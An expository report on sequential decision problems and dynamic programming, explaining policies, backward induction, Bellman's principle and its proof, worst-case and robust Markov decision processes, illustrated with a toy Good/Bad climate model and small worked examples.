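# Provably optimal policy sequences in sequential decision problems: what the guarantee establishes and what it does not

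## Sequential decision problems and their parts

In a sequential decision problem, someone makes several choices in a row, and each choice changes the situation in which the next one is made. For example, a shopkeeper orders stock every week without knowing what customers will buy, and a government sets a limit on emissions and revises it some years later, when the climate and the economy have changed. Today's choice affects which options remain tomorrow and what they are worth, so picking the option that looks best today is not enough. A solution is therefore a set of rules, one for each step, that together specify what to do in every situation that may come up.

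For many of these problems, a computer can find such rules by backward induction, which solves the last step first, and one can prove that no other rules score higher. The proof concerns a problem whose states, actions and rewards somebody had to specify, so one has to know these parts to judge the proof's value.

### Origins and uses

The mathematician Richard Bellman took up the subject in the summer of 1949 at the RAND Corporation, a California research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, and named it dynamic programming. In a recollection reprinted in Dreyfus's *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman says he chose the name in autumn 1950 as a disguise, because Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, hated the word "research". The dates do not fit well, since Wilson took office only in 1953 and MacTutor's *Richard Ernest Bellman* puts Bellman's first publication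 on dynamic programming in 1952.

Bellman first meant the theory for decisions whose outcomes depend on chance. He turned later to control theory, the mathematics of steering a machine or another system, when he saw that the solution to a steering problem is also a rule that gives an action for each condition of the system and amount of time left. Engineers already used this idea and called it feedback control. The theory also has roots in operations research, the mathematical study of how to run an organisation. *Some Applications of the Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) introduced the theory to that field with two worked problems, one with chance and one without. *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) listed its intended uses, including scheduling patients at a clinic, replacing factory machinery and purchasing stock for department stores and the military. *Dynamic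 Programming* (Bellman, 1957) added mathematical economics and communication theory.

The range of problems has grown since. Botta, Jansson and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Decision Problems, Dependent Types and Generic Solutions*, include the knapsack problem (which items to pack under a weight limit) and how to spread consumption over time. Other papers deal with climate policy. Botta, Jansson and Ionescu (2018), in *The impact of uncertainty on optimal emission policies*, studied a deliberately simple model in which a single decision maker sets global emissions step by step. They found that uncertainty about whether anyone will carry out a decision on emissions affects the best course of action more than uncertainty about future technology or about the effects of passing a critical threshold. Botta, Brede and colleagues (2023), in *Responsibility Under Uncertainty*, used a model with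 only eight states to estimate how much a climate decision matters, by comparing the best and worst actions at each step. Both models are useful for showing how far an answer depends on its assumptions, not for forecasting.

### Steps, states and actions

The decision maker chooses at n steps, numbered t = 0, 1, …, n − 1. The **horizon**, n, is the number of steps over which rewards count. Steps can have any length. One climate study that Botta and colleagues cite in their emissions paper has two steps, the first of 10 years and the second of 80. The method that Brede and Botta (2020) examine in *On the Correctness of Monadic Backward Induction* requires the horizon to be known at the outset. They give tic-tac-toe as a case that does not fit, because the number of moves in a game has an upper limit but is not known beforehand.

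The **state**, written s, is what the decision maker can observe and use when choosing at a given step. In the emissions model of 2018, the state consists of the emissions accumulated so far, the current emission level, whether efficient technology for cutting emissions is available, and whether the world is in a good or a bad condition. It includes the current emission level because low emissions now make a decision for low emissions more likely to succeed in the next period, so a decision maker who ignored the level would misjudge the odds. If something in the past affects what can happen next, or the reward it will bring, the modeller has to record it in the state. The state may not fully capture the true condition of the world, for example when the decision maker has only an estimate of some quantity.

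An **action**, written a, is one of the options available in a state. Control theorists call it a control. The available actions can depend on the state and the step. For example, in a scheduling problem that Brede and Botta adapt from a textbook, a machine has to perform four operations, A, B, C and D, once each. B can only come after A, and D only after C. The state is the list of operations already done. At the start, the available actions are A and C. After A and then C, the machine can perform B or D, but after A and then B, only C is available. Three decisions are enough because they leave only one operation for the fourth step.

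A carelessly specified model can contain dead ends, which are states where no action is available although steps remain. In a 2017 paper, Botta and colleagues handle dead ends by tracking which states allow a given number of further steps. Brede and Botta more simply require at least one action in every state.

### Three kinds of dynamics

The **transition function**, next(s, a), describes what taking action a in state s leads to. Its value is the next state, the set of possible next states, or the probability distribution over next states, depending on which of the three kinds of dynamics the problem has.

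In a *deterministic* problem, each action in a given state leads to exactly one next state. The scheduling problem is deterministic. For example, performing B after A always leads to the state "A, B".

In a *non-deterministic* problem, the modeller specifies which next states are possible but not how likely each one is. It would be a mistake to treat them as equally likely, because that is itself a fairly strong claim.

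In a *stochastic* problem the decision maker knows a probability distribution over next states, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. One of Bellman's examples from 1954 has two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and a single digging machine. If the machine digs in Anaconda, then with probability p it extracts a fixed fraction of the gold there and keeps running. Otherwise it extracts nothing and breaks beyond repair. The same rule applies in Bonanza, with a different probability and fraction. The state is the amount of gold left in each mine and whether the machine still runs, and the action is the choice of mine.

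Deterministic dynamics are a special case of both nondeterministic dynamics, when the set of possible next states has only one member, and stochastic dynamics, when a single next state has probability 1.

### Why uncertain dynamics call for policies

Suppose the shopkeeper draws up a list of orders for the next three weeks: 50 items, then 40, then 50. This could be a good plan if sales were certain, but because they are uncertain, the second order piles up in the storeroom after a slow week and leaves the shelves half empty after a busy one. A rule such as "order enough to bring the stock up to 60" does not have this defect, because each order depends on how much stock is left.

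A **policy** is a function that gives an action for every state at one step. The policy for step t is πₜ, and πₜ(s) is the action it gives in state s. A **policy sequence** is a list of policies, one for each remaining step, so for the whole problem it is π₀, π₁, …, πₙ₋₁. In 1954, Bellman used "policy" for a whole sequence of decisions, while Brede and Botta use it only for the rule at a single step.

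When the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is known, the difference between a policy sequence and a fixed list of actions hardly matters. Following the policies from the start and recording the action at each step gives a list that leads through the same states. This no longer works when an action can have several outcomes, because the decision maker may be in any of several states at the next step. The list has the same action for all of them, and that action may be a poor choice in some and unavailable in others. If the listed actions are available in every state, the list amounts to a policy sequence in which each policy ignores the state. Allowing policies therefore keeps every such list as an option and adds others, so the best achievable score cannot fall.

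Bellman argued that to act at any step, the decision maker needs only a rule for choosing that step's decision from the current state. In his view, letting the choice depend on the entire history, or planning all later decisions now, requires too much information. Later decisions can wait until the later states are known. This argument depends on the state already containing everything relevant from the past.

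A policy also covers states that the decision maker may never enter, because when the dynamics are uncertain, it is often impossible to tell in advance which states those are.

### Rewards and the measure

After each action the decision maker receives a **reward**, a number r(s, a, s′) that depends on the state s, the action a and the next state s′. With deterministic dynamics s′ is redundant, since s and a determine it. With uncertain dynamics the same action in the same state can turn out well or badly, so the reward has to be able to vary with s′. Some problems have costs instead of rewards. In the scheduling problem, for example, the cost of setting up the machine for an operation depends on the previous operation. Such problems fit the same form if costs are treated as negative rewards.

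The **total reward** is the sum of the rewards along one possible course of events. If the decision maker passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ and takes the actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁, it is

R = r(s₀, a₀, s₁) + r(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + r(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁, sₙ).

A sum of rewards can represent different preferences about when rewards matter. A modeller who cares less about later rewards can give them smaller weights. Bellman assumed in his general formulation of 1954 that only the final state matters, and a modeller can represent this by setting all rewards before the last step to zero.

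Under deterministic dynamics, a policy sequence and a starting state produce one total reward, which serves as the score. Otherwise they produce many possible totals, and a **measure** reduces these to one number so that policy sequences are easier to compare. The usual measure for stochastic problems is the expected value, the average of the totals weighted by their probabilities. Non-deterministic problems have no probabilities, and a common measure for them is the minimum, the total in the worst case.

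The choice of measure can determine which policy sequence is best. Suppose one sequence yields a total of 10 or 2 with equal probability, and another always yields 5. The first has the higher expected value (6 against 5), but the second has the higher minimum (5 against 2). The transition function does not determine which measure is right, because that depends on how the decision maker wants to treat uncertainty. Brede and Botta therefore do not fix a measure in their framework, noting that the expected value is inadequate in many practical applications.

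### A toy climate problem in two versions

Brede and Botta illustrate the theory with a problem small enough to work through by hand, a simpler problem related to the emissions model of 2018. At every step the world is in one of two states, Good or Bad, and in either state the decision maker can choose one of two actions, Low or High emissions.

The dynamics are non-deterministic. Low emissions in Good keep the world in Good, and High emissions in Bad keep it in Bad. The other two cases are open: with High emissions in Good the world may stay Good or tip into Bad, and with Low emissions in Bad it may recover or stay Bad. In symbols,

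- next(Good, Low) = {Good}
- next(Good, High) = {Good, Bad}
- next(Bad, Low) = {Good, Bad}
- next(Bad, High) = {Bad}

The reward depends only on the action and the next state. It is 3 when Low leads to Good, 2 when High leads to Good, 1 when Low leads to Bad and 0 when High leads to Bad. The measure is the minimum, so the task is to find the policy sequence with the highest worst-case total reward over n steps. Brede and Botta do not fix n.

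The paper gives no probabilities for this example, so the following stochastic variation was made up for this report as an illustration, and its numbers have no basis in climate science. High emissions in Good leave the world in Good with probability 0.8 and tip it into Bad with probability 0.2. Low emissions in Bad bring recovery with probability 0.1 and otherwise leave the world in Bad. The reward for High reaching Good rises from 2 to 4, so High emissions now earn a higher reward than Low ones as long as the world stays Good, but they risk tipping it into a state from which recovery is unlikely. The other rewards are unchanged, and the measure is the expected value.

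| State | Action | Next state | Reward, non-deterministic version | Probability, stochastic version | Reward, stochastic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Low | Good | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Good | High | Good | 2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Good | High | Bad | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Bad | Low | Good | 3 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Bad | Low | Bad | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Bad | High | Bad | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both versions have four possible policies for any one step. Two give the same action in both states, either Low or High. The third gives Low in Good and High in Bad, and the fourth does the reverse.

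## What optimality means and how backward induction proves it

Over three steps, the four policies in the climate example combine into 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 policy sequences. Calling one of them optimal means comparing it with the other 63, and the result can depend on the state from which they are compared. An invented deterministic problem with two steps illustrates this. The decision maker begins in a state called Start and can choose action a, b or c.

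| First action | Reward | Next state | Second action | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | A | the only action pays 0 | 5 |
| b | 3 | B | d pays 4 | 7 |
| b | 3 | B | e pays 1 | 4 |
| c | 10 | C | none available | no second step |

### Three meanings of "optimal at each step"

A policy can be optimal at each step without always taking the largest immediate reward. At Start, c brings the largest immediate reward but leads to a dead end. If c were not available, a would bring the largest immediate reward but a total of only 5, while b followed by d would bring 7. In some problems, looking at the present step is enough. In Bellman's gold-mining problem, for example, comparing the immediate expected gain with the immediate expected loss at each mine gives the best choice. Bellman added that this intuitive rule fails in more complicated problems, for which Karlin and Shapiro had found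 a counterexample.

The phrase can also mean that each action is best if all later policies are optimal. The best action in B is d, so b is worth 3 + 4 = 7 at Start, while a is worth 5 + 0 = 5. Backward induction looks for actions that are optimal in this sense.

Finally, optimality can mean that the decision maker gains nothing by changing one step alone. Suppose a policy sequence gives a at Start and e in B, for a total of 5. Changing only the first action to b lowers the total to 3 + 1 = 4. Changing only e to d has no effect, because the decision maker never enters B. No single change helps, but making both of these changes raises the total to 7.

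The trap exists only because all the totals were counted from Start. If we count from B instead, replacing e with d raises the value from 1 to 4. A policy sequence is optimal if no change to a single step raises the value counted from any state where that change could matter. Game theorists call a similar result the one-shot deviation principle. The decision-problem version follows from the proof of backward induction below.

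### The value function and the definition of optimality

Let σ stand for a policy sequence and V(σ, s) for its value from state s. When no steps remain, the sequence is empty and its value is 0 in every state. Let πσ stand for the sequence that uses policy π now and σ at the later steps. In a deterministic problem, its value is

V(πσ, s) = r(s, a, s′) + V(σ, s′), where a = π(s) and s′ = next(s, a).

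V is the present reward plus the value of the later policies from the next state. If each action has only one possible outcome, applying this equation repeatedly adds up the rewards along the single course of events, so V equals the total reward. The corresponding equality needs further conditions when actions can have several outcomes.

A policy sequence σ is **optimal** if, for every rival policy sequence σ′ for the same steps and for every state s,

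V(σ′, s) ≤ V(σ, s).

The words "for every state" make this a strong requirement, because a single policy sequence has to do at least as well as every rival from all states. It is not obvious that such a sequence exists, since different rivals might excel from different states.

Optimality from one starting state is a weaker requirement than the definition above. Suppose state A had a second action that cost the decision maker 20. A policy sequence that chose b at Start, d in B and this action in A would still be optimal from Start, because it never leads to A, but it would not meet the definition. The difference matters in practice if the decision maker can end up in A anyway, for example because someone carries out the first action wrongly.

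Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, draws the same distinction for problems that begin in a random state. He calls a policy uniformly optimal if it is best for every probability distribution over starting states. If a distribution gives every state a positive probability, a policy that is optimal for it is also uniformly optimal, because a shortfall in any state would lower the average. Otherwise, an optimal policy can contain bad actions in states the decision maker never visits. Grand-Clément compares uniform optimality with subgame perfect equilibrium in game theory, where players' strategies must be good even in parts of the game they never reach. Most algorithms for these problems return uniformly optimal policies, even if the user asked only for an optimal one.

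### Optimal extensions

Backward induction builds a policy sequence from the end, one policy at a time. At each step the later policies σ are already fixed and only the present policy can vary. A policy π is an **optimal extension** of σ if, for every rival policy π′ for the present step and for every state s,

V(π′σ, s) ≤ V(πσ, s).

The definition allows σ itself to be suboptimal. If σ gives e in B, its optimal extension gives a at Start, because 5 is more than 3 + 1. If σ gives d in B, its optimal extension gives b at Start.

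To find an optimal extension, one computes for every state s and every action a available there

Q(s, a) = r(s, a, s′) + V(σ, s′), where s′ = next(s, a),

and lets π(s) be an action with the largest Q. The resulting policy is best from all states at once, because the value from s depends on π only through the action that π gives in s. Choosing an action for one state takes nothing away from another state at the same step. This explains why a single policy sequence can be optimal from everywhere.

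Botta and colleagues reduce the computation to two functions. One returns the largest value of Q over the available actions, and the other returns an action that attains it. If a state has at least one action and only finitely many, a program can compute both functions by comparing the actions one by one.

### Bellman's principle and its proof

The proof of backward induction uses this form of Bellman's principle: if σ is an optimal policy sequence for the later steps and π is an optimal extension of σ, then πσ is an optimal policy sequence.

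To prove it, take any rival sequence π′σ′ and any state s. Let a = π′(s) be the rival's action and s′ = next(s, a) the state to which it leads. Then:

1. V(π′σ′, s) = r(s, a, s′) + V(σ′, s′), by the definition of the value function.
2. r(s, a, s′) + V(σ′, s′) ≤ r(s, a, s′) + V(σ, s′), because σ is optimal and adding the same reward on both sides preserves the order.
3. r(s, a, s′) + V(σ, s′) = V(π′σ, s), again by the definition of the value function.
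4. V(π′σ, s) ≤ V(πσ, s), because π is an optimal extension of σ.

Together, the four lines give V(π′σ′, s) ≤ V(πσ, s). This holds for every rival sequence π′σ′ and every state s, so πσ is optimal.

Lines 1 to 3 of the proof keep the rival sequence's present policy and replace its later policies with σ, which cannot lower the value. Line 4 then replaces the present policy.

Line 2 compares σ with σ′ from s′, the state to which the rival's action leads. The policy π may never lead there, so σ must also be optimal from states that π does not reach. In the example, suppose σ gives e in B. This σ is optimal from A, where there is only one action. Its optimal extension gives a at Start, and a leads to A. The resulting total is 5, although 7 is possible. Bellman's principle does not apply because σ is not optimal from B.

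### Backward induction and its correctness

**Backward induction** starts with the empty policy sequence and adds one policy at a time, from the last step back to step 0. Each added policy is an optimal extension of the sequence built so far.

We can prove by induction that the result is optimal for any number of steps. With zero steps, the only policy sequence is the empty one, which has value 0 from every state, so it is optimal. Suppose the sequence for the last k steps is optimal. Backward induction puts an optimal extension in front of it, and by Bellman's principle the resulting sequence for the last k + 1 steps is also optimal.

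In the example, backward induction first chooses d in B and the only action in A, which gives B the value 4 and A the value 0. It then compares 3 + 4 for b with 5 + 0 for a, and chooses b. The comparison excludes action c because c leaves no second step.

The same proof shows that a policy sequence is optimal if changing one step alone does not help from any state. Every policy in such a sequence is an optimal extension of the policies after it, as in a sequence that backward induction produces.

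One can also write the procedure as an equation for the best achievable values. Let vₖ(s) be the best value from s with k steps left, so that v₀(s) = 0. Then

vₖ(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a, s′) + vₖ₋₁(s′) ], where s′ = next(s, a).

This is the optimality equation, often called the Bellman equation.

There can be more than one optimal policy sequence. If the reward for a were 7 instead of 5, a would be as good as b, and backward induction could return either. All optimal sequences have the same value from every state, since each must do at least as well as the others. Bellman pointed out that all the optimal policies can be found from the best values. When rewards are combined by ordinary addition, one does this by listing every action that attains the maximum at each step and state. A decision maker who cares about something the rewards leave out can use that to choose among the optimal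 policies without lowering the value.

### How much work it saves

Bellman contrasted dynamic programming with the classical approach of listing all possible sequences of decisions and computing the return of each, which becomes impractical even with a moderate number of steps. In the climate example with three steps, backward induction compares two actions in each of two states at each step, which takes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 evaluations of a state-action pair. The classical approach would have to evaluate 64 policy sequences, each from both states. With ten steps, backward induction needs 40 evaluations, while there are 1,048,576 policy sequences. With n steps, m states and k actions in each state, backward induction needs n × m × k evaluations, while the number of policy sequences is k to the power n × m.

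The difference is smaller for a deterministic problem with a known starting state, where it is enough to list action sequences. With two actions, there are only 8 sequences over three steps, few enough to enumerate, and 1,024 over ten steps.

The count of 12 assumes that the program stores the value of each state once it has computed it. Sniedovich and Lew (2006), in *Dynamic Programming: an overview*, note that a program that follows the equation recursively may otherwise compute the same values repeatedly. They describe the method as a recipe in four parts: place the original problem in a family of related problems, find how their solutions depend on each other, solve that relationship, and read off the answer to the original problem. In backward induction, the related problems are those that start from other states and have fewer steps left. The method solves these on the way to solving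 the original problem, so the policy it produces is optimal from every state.

The amount of work also depends on how the modeller divides a problem into steps. Sniedovich and Lew compare two formulations of a knapsack problem in which one may pack any number of each item. In the first, one takes the items in turn and chooses how many copies of each to pack. In the second, one chooses a single item to pack at each step. In a straightforward program, the work grows with the square of the weight limit in the first formulation, but only in proportion to the weight limit in the second.

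### Viable and reachable states

Action c has a reward of 10, more than the optimal total of 7, but no policy sequence for two steps can contain it. Botta and colleagues formalize this restriction using viability. Every state is **viable** for zero steps. A state is viable for k + 1 steps if at least one of its actions leads to a state that is viable for k steps. In the example, Start is viable for two steps and A and B are viable for one, but C is viable only for zero. With k + 1 steps remaining, a policy may choose only actions that lead to states viable for k steps, and it needs no action for states that are not viable for k + 1 steps.

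Whether c should be excluded depends on the problem, not on the proof. If the decision maker may take the 10 and stop, the modeller should give C an action that yields 0. Then c followed by this action is optimal, with a total of 10. A modeller who leaves C without actions treats ending early as unacceptable.

A state is **reachable** if it is a possible starting state or if some action leads to it from a reachable state, whether or not the policy sequence in use gives that action. If the decision maker always begins in Start, then A, B and C are all reachable, and B remains reachable under a sequence that gives action a. One can restrict the definition of optimality to reachable states without weakening the proof, because if s is reachable, so is the state s′ that the rival's action leads to, and line 2 still holds. This saves the work of finding actions for states that cannot occur.

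Botta and colleagues illustrate viability and reachability with a grid of five columns, in which the decision maker at each step moves one column left or right or stays put. In this example, only the rightmost column is open at step 3, and only the three leftmost are open at step 6. Someone who starts in the leftmost column can make two moves and is then stuck, because the rightmost column is too far away. From the second column, the only viable first move is to the right. At step 5 the rightmost column is reachable but not viable for another step, since neither it nor its only neighbour is open at step 6. The leftmost column at step 6 is open but unreachable, because three moves from the rightmost column lead at most to the second.

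### Bellman's own wording

Bellman stated the principle in the opposite direction. He wrote in his 1954 paper, and almost word for word in his 1957 book, that whatever the initial state and initial decision of an optimal policy, "the remaining decisions must constitute an optimal policy" for the resulting state. His version starts from an optimal plan and concludes that its tail, the part after the first decision, is also optimal, whereas the proof of backward induction starts from an optimal tail and concludes that the extended plan is optimal.

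For deterministic problems with ordinary addition, a short argument proves the tail property. If the tail of an optimal plan were not optimal from the state where it begins, replacing it with a better tail and keeping the first decision would raise the total, so the plan could not have been optimal. Bellman's 1957 book introduces the principle with a deterministic case in which only the final state counts, and Sniedovich and Lew agree with him that a proof by contradiction is immediate in that case.

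This argument requires that a strictly better tail always produce a strictly better total. Line 2 of the earlier proof requires only that a better tail never produce a worse total. The difference can matter when a plan's score is not a sum. Suppose a lorry crosses a bridge that bears 3 tonnes, then takes one that bears either 5 or 8 tonnes, and a route's score is the heaviest load that can cross both its bridges. Both routes score 3, so both are optimal, although the tail with the 5-tonne bridge is worse. Backward induction still returns an optimal route, the one with the 8-tonne bridge. The tail property can fail for a similar reason when actions have several possible outcomes and the score is the worst case.

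The phrase "whatever the initial state and the initial decision" causes a further difficulty. Taken literally, it means that the later decisions are good even after a foolish first decision, which need not be true of a plan that is optimal only from one starting state. *An Informal Look at the Principle of Optimality* gives a counterexample to one interpretation of the principle in a stochastic problem. The plan includes a foolish action in a state that can be reached, but only with probability zero. The action does not affect the expected value, so the plan is still optimal even though its remaining decisions in that state are poor. One can make the principle hold by weakening the definition of optimality, but the paper advises relying on the optimality equations or the optimality criterion instead of the principle.

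### What the proof uses

Apart from viability, the proof and the computation of optimal extensions use three properties:

- The values form a total preorder. Every value is at least as good as itself, "at least as good as" carries over from one comparison to the next, and any two values are comparable. Two different values may be equally good.
- Addition is monotone. If one value is at least as good as another, it remains so after one adds the same reward to both.
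- In every state, some available action attains the maximum of Q.

The four-line proof of Bellman's principle needs only the preorder's reflexivity and transitivity, together with monotone addition, as Brede and Botta note for their more general version. Comparability matters earlier, when one looks for an action at least as good as all the others.

The present reward can be combined with the value of what follows in any way that is monotone, not only by addition. Iwamoto (1977), in *The Second Principle of Optimality*, observes that work on dynamic programming had assumed monotonicity, sometimes without saying so, and had also assumed that the total reward could be computed recursively. Multiplication is monotone if no reward is negative, but otherwise it may not be. Suppose the first reward is −2 and the decision maker can then choose between 3 and 5. Backward induction chooses 5 because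 it is larger, which gives a product of −10, although choosing 3 would have given a better product of −6.

A maximum always exists if the number of actions is finite and not zero, but it may not exist if there are infinitely many. For example, if the decision maker can choose any number below 1 and receives that number as the reward, there is always a better choice, so there is no optimal extension and no optimal policy sequence. Bellman acknowledged a related difficulty for processes that never end, where one must first use the least upper bound and then show, under suitable assumptions, that some policy attains it.

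### When values are only partially ordered

Some decision makers care about several things and are unwilling to trade one for another. Their rewards may be pairs of numbers, such as one for income and one for safety, where one pair is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good in both respects. This order is partial because some pairs, such as (3, 0) and (0, 3), are not comparable. If a state's only two actions yield these pairs, neither action is at least as good as the other, so no optimal extension exists.

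Backward induction can produce a plan that another plan beats if each choice is only required to be unbeaten given the later ones. Suppose rewards are pairs of income and safety. Action x pays (0, 0) and leads to a state where the decision maker can choose between (3, 0) and (0, 3). Action y pays (0, 2), and nothing follows. Neither of the later rewards beats the other, so a program may keep (3, 0) and discard (0, 3). At the first step, x is then worth (3, 0) and y is worth (0, 2). Neither beats the other, so the program may choose y. But x followed by (0, 3) beats y, because it has the same income and more safety. Line 2 of the proof fails here because it requires the chosen tail to be at least as good as every rival, and we know only that no rival is strictly better.

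One remedy for deterministic problems is to keep all unbeaten totals for each state, here both (3, 0) and (0, 3), and compare plans only at the end, although the lists can become long as the number of steps grows. Another remedy is to add weighted income and safety, which restores a total preorder but requires the decision maker to say how much safety is worth.

Mathematicians have also extended the theory. According to *Sufficient and necessary conditions for Dynamic Programming in Valuation-Based Systems* (2015), much of the earlier work treated dynamic programming as a way to optimise real-valued functions, while Mitten and later Shenoy allowed values from any ordered set. *Dynamic Programs on Partially Ordered Sets* (2023) represents a dynamic program as a family of operators on a partially ordered set and gives conditions under which Bellman's principle holds. In *Dynamic Programming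 in Ordered Vector Space*, Stachurski and Peng (2025) get sharper results by also assuming that the ordered objects can be added and scaled. They show that optimal policies exist in applications that include risk-sensitive preferences and discount rates that vary with the state.

Even when all values are ordinary numbers, value functions are only partially ordered, since one policy sequence may be better from Good and another better from Bad. Backward induction still works because a policy can take the best action in each state separately. When values are pairs of income and safety, choosing actions separately doesn't resolve the conflict, because it arises within a single state.

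## Non-deterministic dynamics: guarantees for the worst case

In a non-deterministic problem, scoring by the minimum gives a policy sequence the lowest total it can produce. A score of 9 means that the decision maker will receive at least 9, provided that the model lists every next state that can occur.

The value function becomes

V(πσ, s) = min over s′ in next(s, a) of [ r(s, a, s′) + V(σ, s′) ], where a = π(s).

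Taking the minimum one step at a time gives the lowest total reward over whole courses of events, because the lowest total from s is the reward for some transition plus the lowest total from the state it leads to.

Bellman's principle still holds, with a small change to its proof. A rival's action now leads to a set of states, so line 2 has to compare the later policies σ and σ′ from each of them. Since σ is optimal, replacing σ′ with σ lowers none of the numbers over which the minimum runs, so it cannot lower the minimum. The other lines need only the new definition of V. The optimality equation is

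vₖ(s) = max over a of min over s′ in next(s, a) of [ r(s, a, s′) + vₖ₋₁(s′) ].

### The climate example over three steps

In the non-deterministic version of the climate example, backward induction compares these worst-case totals:

| Steps left | Good, Low | Good, High | Bad, Low | Bad, High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | min(2, 0) = 0 | min(3, 1) = 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 + 3 = 6 | min(2 + 3, 0 + 1) = 1 | min(3 + 3, 1 + 1) = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
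| 3 | 3 + 6 = 9 | min(2 + 6, 0 + 2) = 2 | min(3 + 6, 1 + 2) = 3 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

Low is the better action in every row and both states. The best values are 3, 6 and 9 from Good and 1, 2 and 3 from Bad, or 3n and n with n steps left. Brede and Botta likewise give "always Low" as the answer for any number of steps.

This result depends little on assuming the worst case. In Good, Low yields more reward than High can and keeps the world in the better state. In Bad, even the worse outcome of Low yields more reward than High and leaves the world no worse off.

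### What the minimum leaves undecided

The minimum depends only on the worst outcome. If High emissions that leave the world in Good yielded 1,000 instead of 2, backward induction would still choose Low everywhere, because tipping into Bad would still yield 0. A decision maker who thinks tipping very unlikely may find this too cautious, but the model does not represent how likely each outcome is.

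Ties are also common. Suppose one action yields a total of 0 in both of its possible next states, and another yields 0 in one and 10 in the other. Both actions have a minimum total of 0, so both are worst-case optimal and backward induction may return either, although the second is never worse and may be much better.

A worst-case optimal policy sequence can choose a suboptimal action in a state that it reaches. Suppose the first action leads to either X or Y. In X, every action gives a reward of 0. In Y, the available rewards are 5 and 1. The possible totals are 0 and 5 if the sequence takes 5 in Y, and 0 and 1 if it takes 1. The minimum is 0 either way, so the sequence that takes 1 is optimal from the start. If Y cannot occur at the first step, this sequence also meets the full definition of optimality, under which sequences are compared only from the states in which they begin. By contrast,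 in a deterministic problem with ordinary addition, an optimal policy sequence can choose suboptimal actions only in states that it never reaches.

The climate example has the same fault. Suppose there are two steps, starting in Bad, and the policy sequence prescribes Low at the first step. At the last step it prescribes Low in Bad but High in Good. If the world stays Bad, the total is 1 + 1 = 2. If it recovers, the total is at least 3 + 0 = 3. The minimum is therefore 2, and no sequence starting from Bad has a higher minimum. After a recovery, however, the sequence guarantees only 0 for the last step, when Low would yield 3.

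Backward induction avoids this fault because it solves the last step separately for each state. It compares 5 with 1 in Y, and Low with High in Good, before it evaluates earlier steps. A proof that a sequence has the best worst-case total from the start does not rule out poor choices at later steps, so anyone who finds a sequence by another method has to check its later policies too.

Backward induction can also break ties among the actions that attain the best minimum by using a second criterion, such as the highest possible total, which would select {0, 10} over {0, 0}. But this procedure can miss the highest possible total among all sequences that are worst-case optimal from the start. Suppose that in Y the decision maker could choose between 2 for certain and a gamble that pays 1 or 10. Backward induction takes the 2, because its minimum is higher. The gamble would raise the highest possible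 total from 2 to 10 and leave the overall minimum at 0, but it would lower the guarantee in Y from 2 to 1.

### When the probabilities lie in a range

Researchers call a stochastic sequential decision problem a **Markov decision process**. Often a modeller has only partial knowledge of the transition probabilities, for example because they are estimates from limited data. In a **robust** Markov decision process, the modeller knows only that the transition function P lies in an uncertainty set U. The score of a policy sequence is its lowest expected total reward under any P in U. Researchers often picture an adversary who sees the policy sequence and then picks the worst P in U.

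For example, at the last step of the stochastic climate example, if the state is Good, High has an expected reward of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, compared with 3 for Low. If the modeller knows only that the probability of staying in Good under High is between 0.7 and 0.9, the worst-case expected reward of High is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, so Low is the better action in the worst case.

An exercise in Grand-Clément's notes considers a set estimated from data. Suppose a statistical procedure produces a set that contains the true transition function with probability 95%. Then, with probability at least 95%, a policy that is optimal for this set has a true expected total at least as high as its computed worst-case score. This holds because whenever the true function is in the set, it can't give the policy a lower total than the worst member does.

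### Rectangular sets and the robust Bellman equation

Backward induction requires the adversary's choices to separate in the same way as the decision maker's. The set U is **sa-rectangular** if it consists of every combination formed by picking one distribution from a set U(s, a) for each state-action pair (s, a). The adversary's choice for one pair then does not restrict its choice for another.

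The set is **s-rectangular** if the choices for different states are independent, even if the choices for different actions in the same state are not. Each state s has a set U(s), and each member of U(s) describes the distributions for all actions in s together. The same unknown quantity may therefore affect different actions in one state, but not actions in different states. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular.

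For an sa-rectangular set, the robust Bellman equation is

vₖ(s) = max over a of min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + vₖ₋₁(s′) ],

where the sum runs over s′. If U(s, a) contains every distribution over the states in next(s, a), the minimum puts all the probability on the worst next state, and the equation becomes the one for non-deterministic problems.

For an s-rectangular set, the decision maker chooses a probability x(a) for each action:

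vₖ(s) = max over x of min over P in U(s) of Σ x(a) P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + vₖ₋₁(s′) ],

where the sum runs over a and s′. Grand-Clément states the equation for problems that never end, in which a constant discount factor reduces the weight of later rewards. The results carry over to a fixed horizon if one treats the same state at two steps as two states, which means that the adversary may choose a different distribution at each step.

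*Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clement, 2018) summarises the original results. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) showed that, for sa-rectangular sets, one can efficiently compute an optimal policy, which need not randomise. Wiesemann and colleagues (2013) gave an efficient method for s-rectangular sets, for which the optimal policy may have to randomise.

When the uncertainty set is s-rectangular but not sa-rectangular, randomizing between actions can guarantee more than always choosing the same one. Suppose that in a single state, action a pays 1 with probability p and action b pays 1 with probability 1 − p, where p lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Always choosing a guarantees an expected reward of only 0.2, because p may be 0.2, and always choosing b guarantees the same, because p may be 0.8. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5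 for every p. If the set were sa-rectangular, the adversary could set both actions' probabilities of paying to 0.2, and the coin toss would also guarantee only 0.2.

The guarantee of 0.5 requires that p does not depend on how the coin lands. Grand-Clément objects that it may be hard to explain to doctors why a random number should decide between treatments. The optimal probabilities can also be irrational. In one of his examples, with two states, two actions and one unknown p, the optimal policy takes one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73. A computer can only approximate this number, although that hardly matters in practice.

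### When two steps depend on the same unknown

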